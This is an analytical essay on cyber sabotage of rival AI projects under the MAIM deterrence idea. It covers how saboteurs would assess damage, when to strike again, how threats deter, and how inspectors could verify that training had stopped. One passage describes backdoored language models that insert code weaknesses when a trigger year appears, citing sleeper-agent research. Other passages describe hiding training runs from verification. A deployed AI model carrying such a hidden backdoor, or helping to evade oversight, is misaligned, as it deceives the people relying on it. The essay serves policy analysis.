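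Model releases are one-sided evidence. If a rival releases a model with the capability that the saboteur wanted to delay, it has certainly reached that capability and can no longer pretend that the sabotage ruined its work. If it releases nothing, it may be in trouble, or it may be holding back a good model.

A company that delays a release loses sales and may lose customers to competitors who release first. The loss is much smaller if the developer mainly wants to use the model internally, for example to speed up its own research. A government interested in military uses might even prefer to keep a finished model secret. A missing release is therefore better evidence of damage at a company that depends on subscription revenue than in a state programme, and a saboteur would probably be more worried about the state programme.

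### How deception changes the odds

In the earlier example, a model was late 80 percent of the time if the attack had done lasting damage and 40 percent if it hadn't, so a late release raised the probability of lasting damage from 50 to 67 percent.

Now suppose that an unharmed target sometimes fakes damage. It would have released on time in 60 percent of cases, but in half of those it delays on purpose, so it is late 40 + 30 = 70 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.14, and a late release raises the probability of lasting damage only from 50 to 53 percent.

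A saboteur that doesn't know about the pretence will still put the probability of lasting damage at 67 percent after a late release. The target can't systematically fool a saboteur that does know, but it can make the evidence worthless. Unharmed targets are now on time less often, so an on-time release is weaker evidence against lasting damage, and it leaves the probability at 40 percent instead of 25. Averaged over late and on-time releases, the saboteur's estimate stays at its initial 50 percent.

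Harmed targets can also hide the damage, for example by releasing a weaker model on schedule. If this reduced their chance of being late from 80 to 50 percent while unharmed targets kept faking delays, a late release would lower the probability of lasting damage to 42 percent. Few saboteurs would risk treating a late release as evidence against lasting damage, because they would have to know a great deal about their rival's habits.

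The possibility of deception weakens a sign of damage less if the target would lose a lot by faking it. Suppose a site goes dark for a month in 15 percent of cases when an attack has done lasting damage, and in only 1 percent when it hasn't, including the rare cases in which the target is pretending. The likelihood ratio is 15, so a saboteur that starts from even odds and sees a dark site can be about 94 percent confident that the attack did lasting damage. But 85 percent of such attacks would not produce this sign, so the saboteur will usually have to rely on evidence that is easier to fake.

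### The saboteur's bluff

A saboteur can also lie about the damage. Delaney suggests that China might falsely claim to have tampered with an American model. This could work because the developer can't easily prove that the model is sound. A tampered model can pass every ordinary test if it has a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

Such behaviour can survive standard safety training, as Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024. Later that year, other Anthropic researchers reported that a simple detector based on the models' internal activity predicted almost perfectly when these models were about to misbehave. That is encouraging, but the researchers were examining backdoors their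 own colleagues had built. A developer responding to a saboteur's claim doesn't know what to look for, or whether there is anything to find.

Suppose the developer thinks the claim has a 10 percent chance of being true, and has a test that would find a real backdoor 60 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance of a backdoor falls to 0.04 ÷ 0.94, or about 4 percent. The developer might accept that risk for a chatbot that helps people write letters. An air force probably wouldn't accept it for a model that helps direct missiles, and might wait for more tests or ask for a new model trained from a clean checkpoint. Either choice would gain the saboteur time, even if they had never touched a file.

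The Falklands War offers a rough parallel. British planners had concluded that raids on Argentine targets weren't feasible without airfields in South America. But before the Vulcan raids, Britain's air chief, Sir Michael Beetham, suggested letting it be known that the bombers could reach the Argentine mainland, which might make Argentina keep fighters in the north, away from the British fleet. *Corporate Lessons?* describes an apparently false newspaper story that Chile had secretly agreed to let the Vulcans use one of its bases. The British ambassador in Chile wanted to discourage such stories, but the reports of possible raids still raised doubts in Argentina.

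If a saboteur announces a backdoor, the target has some reason to suspect a bluff, since a saboteur that hoped to use a real one later would keep quiet to avoid starting a search. But a saboteur that mainly wanted to delay the model might announce a real backdoor. A saboteur could also make a false claim more believable by producing a genuine stolen file. The file would prove that someone had been inside the network but not that they had altered the model, a difference that nervous managers might overlook. It would also help the target's investigators work out where the intruder had been.

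Bluffs are likely to become less effective with repetition. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" with little consequence, so the United States might mistake a real threat for a bluff. He thinks China could show it was serious by escalating gradually. A false claim of tampering would undermine that effort if the target later established that the model was sound, because the target would then be slower to believe the next warning.

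The saboteur would still have to find out whether its bluff had worked, and the evidence would be poor. If the target believed the claim, it might delay the model, keep it away from military work and spend months checking it. But a target that didn't believe it could announce the same measures and keep using the model in secret.

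## How much confidence a decision requires

A saboteur that can't tell whether its attack worked still has to decide what to do next, and how sure it needs to be depends on the decision. Its leaders may be considering a second attack, or hoping that the threat of one will deter the rival. If the attack was meant to enforce an international agreement, the other members have to decide whether they can treat the violation as stopped.

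### Striking again

U.S. doctrine defines a re-attack recommendation as systematic advice to the commander, based on the damage assessment and a separate assessment of how well the weapon performed. Planners need both assessments to decide how to strike again. If a bomb failed to explode, they can send another of the same kind. If it exploded where they wanted and the target still works, they probably need a different weapon or aim point. They may recommend another strike because the first fell short of its task or the target has since recovered, or advise against one because the target no longer matters enough to justify the risk or the use of a scarce weapon.

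Leaders who aren't sure whether the first attack worked should strike again when the chance that it failed, multiplied by the loss from leaving that failure uncorrected, exceeds the loss from another strike. If an uncorrected failure would mean a loss of 100, in whatever units the leaders use, and another strike would mean a loss of 10, striking again is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 10 percent. Holding back therefore requires at least 90 percent confidence that the first attack worked.

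The doctrine's confidence bands don't fit this threshold well. PROBABLE covers 50 to 94 percent, so a leader who hears only that success is PROBABLE can't apply the rule.

Much of the evidence a saboteur can collect is too weak to change the decision. In the earlier examples, the probability of lasting damage stayed well below 90 percent whether the next model was late or on time, so the leaders would strike again either way and would gain nothing by waiting for the release. A site that stayed dark for a month would justify not striking again, but most successful attacks wouldn't produce that sign. The doctrine's assumption that the target's backups work also makes a second strike more likely.

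A saboteur that cannot assess the damage will therefore attack projects that it has already stopped. Suppose each attack has an independent 70 percent chance of success, with the same costs as before. Without assessment, the best plan is to strike a second time regardless. That costs 10 for the strike and leaves a 9 percent chance that both attacks failed, for an expected cost of 10 + 9 = 19. The second strike is unnecessary in 70 percent of cases. A saboteur that learned the result of each attack at once, and struck again only after a failure, would need 0.43 extra strikes on average, at a cost of 4.3. Such assessment would save it almost 15, more than the cost of a strike.

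Poor assessment can also favour heavier attacks. The escalation ladder in the MAIM proposal runs from covert sabotage up to wider hostilities. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's analysis of the proposal, points out that a state unsure whether the milder methods will work may have to try them to find out whether it needs the harsher ones. If it can't tell whether a cyberattack worked, it may conclude that it needs a harsher method. A missile strike also has the advantage that satellites can photograph the damage.

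*Against racing to AGI* raises a similar worry. If AI projects become so secure that cyberattacks can't do enough damage, a state that fears for its survival may see few alternatives to missiles. The paper doubts that even well-resourced states can easily do severe, targeted damage by cyberattack, since few cyberattacks have been very damaging, even in wartime. It dates from 2025, and attackers' tools have improved since. But a state that wrongly believed its cyberattacks were failing would feel the same pressure to use missiles.

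### When a second strike is a mistake

The simple rule assumes that a second strike would certainly succeed where the first failed. But the second strike may fail too, quite possibly for the same reason. If the first strike hit a data centre that the target had already stopped using for the run, a second strike there won't affect the run either.

Another attack can also reveal who is responsible. A company may put one strange fault down to bad luck, but two in a month will probably start an investigation. The rival may then retaliate. The table shows how these possibilities change the confidence that leaders need before they hold back:

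| Assumptions | Confidence in the first attack that justifies restraint |
|---|---|
| An uncorrected failure costs 100, and another strike costs 10 and always works | 90% |
| The second strike works only half the time | 80% |
| The second strike works half the time and has a 10 percent chance of causing a crisis that costs 200 | 40% |
| The same, but an uncorrected failure costs 1,000 | 94% |

In the third row, the crisis adds 20 to the cost of the strike, bringing it to 30, while the benefit is half the chance that the first attack failed times 100. The leaders should therefore hold back unless they think that chance is above 60 percent. Much weaker evidence that the first attack succeeded is enough to justify restraint here than in the first row.

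The last row describes leaders who believe that a rival's superintelligence would threaten their state's survival. They need to be so confident the first attack worked that they will almost always want another. But leaders who rate the harm of losing the race so highly should rate the harm of a war between nuclear powers on the same scale. If they put the harm from the crisis at 2,000 instead of 200, the required confidence falls from 94 to 58 percent.

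Nobody can measure these harms precisely, and leaders who want to strike can easily choose numbers that justify it. Writing the numbers down at least shows which assumption the decision depends on. An analyst who reports a 75 percent chance of success can then tell the leaders that the case for another attack depends on their estimate of the risk of war, and that better intelligence about the data centre won't improve that estimate.

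### Whether a doubtful threat deters

Deterrence depends on what the target believes. A state may be deterred by the threat of an attack that would have failed, or ignore the threat of one that would have ruined its project.

Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that doubts about success make the threat of sabotage less credible. In their account, a state practising MAIM must be able to threaten an attack unless it gets something, such as a halt to the rival's project. The rival will take the threat seriously only if it thinks the state would attack. Before attacking, the state has to weigh the chance of success against the risk of retaliation. They think success is uncertain because the target might rebuild its data centres or train elsewhere. They also note that a 2018 review of U.S. nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A state that doubts its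 attack would work may not take that risk, and a rival that realises this can continue its project.

Suppose a state values stopping a rival at 100 and puts the harm it expects from retaliation at 30. An attack is worthwhile only if it has at least a 30 percent chance of success. If the rival can reduce that chance from 40 to 20 percent by protecting its data centres, the state no longer has a reason to carry out its threat. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an action by making it likely to fail.

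The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how much doubt is too much. If stopping the rival were worth 1,000, a 3 percent chance of success would be enough. Wildeford and Delaney compare sabotage with nuclear retaliation, which is very likely to succeed, but a threat doesn't need to meet that standard. Their argument is stronger when they question whether leaders would believe the stakes were so high. A government is unlikely to risk a nuclear war on a 3 percent chance unless it is convinced that superintelligence would let its rival dominate the world.

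Delaney later made rough estimates of the probability of each step in this chain. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave China almost powerless. If so, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that China will use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it does, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The probability of all three is therefore about 25 percent. These are one analyst's judgments, but they illustrate how someone can doubt each step and still think the whole outcome likely enough to plan for.

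### Whether delay is enough

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, made a different objection in 2025. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halts its own AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, because either way it loses the project, so it may prefer to race and hope that the sabotage fails. Suppose that the state has a 10 percent chance of succeeding despite sabotage, that success would be worth 100 to it, and that the attempt would use resources worth 5. Racing is then worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 more than halting.

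Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates the rest of the three researchers' case. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also argued that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that a state that reached superintelligence first might be able to prevent the attack. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other obsessively and could easily misread what it saw.

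The point about hundreds of targets applies to a campaign against a whole industry. A saboteur that wants to delay one training run may need to reach only one site, at least until the run moves. Doubtful intelligence is a problem in both cases, and a bigger one after an attack, because a government's estimate of how much time is left then depends on doubtful estimates of both its rival's progress and the damage.

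MIRI's Abecassis thinks that sabotage can delay a rival's AI project but probably can't stop it from succeeding. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier copy. AI chips may also be harder to attack than Iran's centrifuges were, because different organisations operate different kinds. Engineers could stop an attack from spreading by cutting the power. Abecassis has watched tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed progress but never stopped it. He admits that the sample is limited, and players in an exercise can only guess what a real attack would do.

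If sabotage only causes delay, a state seeking world dominance may decide that dominance is worth the delay. Abecassis concludes that the saboteur would probably have to threaten broader punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would carry a much greater risk of war. But he adds that delay might be enough, because governments often avoid gambles, and one that expected to lose an enormous investment might hold back even if the odds slightly favoured racing.

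A strategy of repeated delay depends heavily on damage assessment. Suppose a state attacks once a month and believes that each attack delays its rival by a month. It will think that the rival is making no progress. If each attack really delays the rival by only a week, the rival makes about three weeks of progress a month, and the saboteur may not find out until the finished model appears.

### Deterring without stopping the project

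Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage doesn't have to stop a project to be useful. They say critics wrongly judge MAIM as a form of retaliation, when it is closer to American efforts to keep Iran from developing nuclear weapons. A state would begin with mild attacks to show that it was worried and prepared to do more. It would tie its threats to especially dangerous work, above all fully automated AI research, to give rivals a reason to choose safer methods.

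Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the threat to impose costs even if nobody carries it out, because a rival determined to go on would have to spend money on protection and would have less for research. In the example above, racing was worth 5 more than halting. If protection raises the cost of trying from 5 to 15, halting becomes the better choice. But a developer pays for protection because it expects the protection to work. If the same spending raises its chance of getting past the saboteurs from 10 to 30 percent, racing is worth 30 − 15 = 15 more than halting, and the threat has made the rival better protected and more determined. They answer that such a rival would at least have revealed its intentions, and that other states could then justify stronger action.

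A saboteur that only wants to signal resolve needs much less damage assessment than one that wants to delay its rival. The signal can still work if the run restarts in nine hours, provided the rival's leaders know that somebody attacked it and can guess why.

That condition conflicts with secrecy. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence doesn't require anyone to attribute an attack, because the general risk of sabotage can discourage a project whoever might carry it out. This is reasonable for the general risk, but if an attack is meant to communicate one state's growing alarm, the rival can't learn that from a fault its engineers blame on a bad network switch. The saboteur would have to make the attack obvious or claim it in private, and would lose some of the protection that made cyber sabotage attractive.

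Even when the developer notices an attack, the two sides can disagree about how much damage it did. The developer knows from its own records how long the run was down, while the saboteur can only estimate it. If the developer loses an afternoon and the saboteur thinks it lost a month, the saboteur will consider its threat much stronger than the developer does, and each could then expect the other to back down.

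Hendrycks and Khoja point out that vague threats can deter. American generals have suggested that they might use nuclear weapons after a destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The threat has no precise trigger, yet nobody has taken down the U.S. power grid by cyberattack. This is weak evidence that the threat worked, since rivals may have held back for other reasons, such as having nothing to gain in peacetime.

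States can partly choose how easy their AI projects are to attack. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race might not want AI companies to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity. Without it, rivals could see more of each other's projects and disrupt them with cyberattacks, which are less likely than missiles to start a war. Rivals could also see more of the damage those attacks caused.

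Some of the RAND critics want to make AI projects harder to sabotage. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States protect its own by hiding, dispersing and duplicating parts of them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the AI industry more resilient. A saboteur facing such defences would be less likely to succeed and less likely to learn the result. If it foresaw this, it might never attack. If it attacked anyway, it would have more reason to attack again, because the first attack would be more likely to have failed and the result would be harder to confirm.

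### When other states can treat a violation as stopped

Members of an international agreement need to know whether the forbidden work has stopped and whether it has resumed somewhere else. They don't have to calculate how far the violator has fallen behind. Inspectors can answer the first question fairly well if they can enter the site.

The simplest proof that training has stopped is that the chips are switched off. Under Article VII of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, members would accept continuous checks on how they use the chips at declared sites. If those checks couldn't provide enough assurance, the operator would have to turn the chips off and let inspectors keep confirming that they stayed off. After an attack, inspectors could use the same procedure without knowing which machines the saboteur had damaged or how long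 repairs would take.

If the site continues with permitted work, inspectors need to know what the chips are doing. Power records would show when the machines stopped and restarted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that such measurements may also distinguish developing a model from customers' everyday use of it. A meter inside the building could record short stoppages that a satellite would miss, but it couldn't show which checkpoint the engineers had loaded.

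Chip inventories would help assess a different part of recovery. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes cameras inside data centres and joint monitoring of the gates through which equipment passes. It rates gate monitoring as highly feasible and estimates that it could be ready in under two years. After an attack, these measures could show whether the company had brought in replacement chips or taken working ones away. But a developer that already has chips elsewhere can move a run by sending a checkpoint over the network, which gate monitoring would not detect.

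Records of network traffic could help to establish when the run resumed after an attack and whether the site was doing anything undeclared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a system that records a hash of everything entering or leaving a data centre, along with the time. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the code. If inspectors later ask, the operator has to show that its declared work matches the recorded traffic.

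Inspectors could also repeat part of the declared work on machines they trust and compare the results, as the draft treaty proposes. This could directly test a company's statement that it had gone back to a checkpoint from three weeks earlier. But sabotage might make the comparison misleading. If the attack had made the original machines compute wrong answers, the results wouldn't match, and inspectors might mistake the damage for a false declaration. Damage from altered training data could remain hidden, because the repeated work would use the same data and could match perfectly.

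Monitoring systems have to be in place before the attack, because inspectors who arrive afterwards would otherwise depend on the company's own logs. The attack might also disable the monitoring equipment, leaving a gap in the records for the period the other members want to see.

### Sites that nobody declared

All the checks at declared sites fail if the developer has continued the run elsewhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and divides enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from escaping control, and finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as developers learn to do dangerous work with less computing power.

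New chips are relatively easy to track because so few companies can make them. One firm, TSMC, does most of the advanced packaging for AI chips, and only three firms make the high-speed memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think a tracking system could work today, and that states could halt production if the system failed. After an attack, this would make it hard for the target to replace many destroyed chips in secret. Tracking new chips wouldn't reveal any the target had hidden before the agreement began.

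Epoch AI had identified the owners of 15.7 million of the roughly 20.2 million leading AI chips in the figures Koopmanschap and Barten use. They think investigators could probably trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Tracing a chip to its owner doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had matched only 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites.

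Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents, because their cooling equipment looks odd beside a fairly small building. An automated classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every site above that size in its test and missed all four below it. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container. These limits apply when owners aren't trying to hide their sites. If a state is trying to hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

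At the chip speed used earlier, a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run a hundred times larger than DeepSeek-V3's in about five weeks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that hidden training is harder to detect when it is spread across many small clusters than when it is done at a single site.

Some of the suggested hiding places may not be practical. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could evade an agreement by training models on the seabed, and notes that it is unclear whether this is feasible for frontier models. But an ordinary site, such as an undeclared hall in an industrial district that uses the same steady power as a factory, might be enough to cause trouble.

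Suppose inspectors are 99 percent sure that the forbidden run has stopped at the declared site, but think there is an independent 10 percent chance that it has continued at a hidden one. They can then be only about 89 percent sure (0.99 × 0.90) that it has stopped altogether. Perfect instruments at the declared site would raise that only to 90 percent. To be much surer, inspectors would have to look for a hidden site, using supplier records, intelligence and interviews with the people who would be needed to run one.

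Members may accept 89 percent if they can keep looking and act again later, but they may want far more before disbanding the coalition or letting the violator buy chips. Koopmanschap and Barten don't work out how states should respond once they find a violation, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. These may be the hardest problems after an act of sabotage.

### Why a sabotaged state might refuse inspectors

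A state that has just suffered an attack has good reason to keep inspectors out. Even an honest inspector's report could give the saboteur a damage assessment to use in planning the next attack, showing which methods had worked, how quickly the engineers recovered and where the backups were. If the saboteur is a party to the agreement, it might receive the report officially.

A state may refuse inspections to protect commercial or military secrets, or to avoid proving that it broke the rules, so refusal is only weak evidence that the work is continuing. Suppose a state would refuse inspectors 90 percent of the time if it had resumed the forbidden run, and 60 percent of the time if it hadn't. If the probability that it had resumed was 50 percent beforehand, a refusal raises it to only 60 percent. Iran's suspension of inspections after the 2025 strikes was similarly ambiguous.

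Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will give states a reason to accept inspections, which could later supplement spying and sabotage as the basis for deterrence. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a state needs to monitor its rival to know when to threaten an attack but gets the ability to monitor only after the threat has worked. The state could threaten other targets instead, though he warns that transparency obtained by coercion would need very careful checking. A government that opens a site to avoid a missile strike has a strong incentive to control which site inspectors see.

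An agreement could make refusing inspections less attractive. Under the draft treaty, the saboteur must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ceased, so an innocent state could let inspectors in to end the attacks. That incentive would be stronger if the inspectors told the members only whether the work had stopped, and not the technical details of the damage. The saboteur might object, because it would need those details to judge how well its attack had worked. It would have to choose between getting them and getting a reliable answer about whether it still had a reason to attack.
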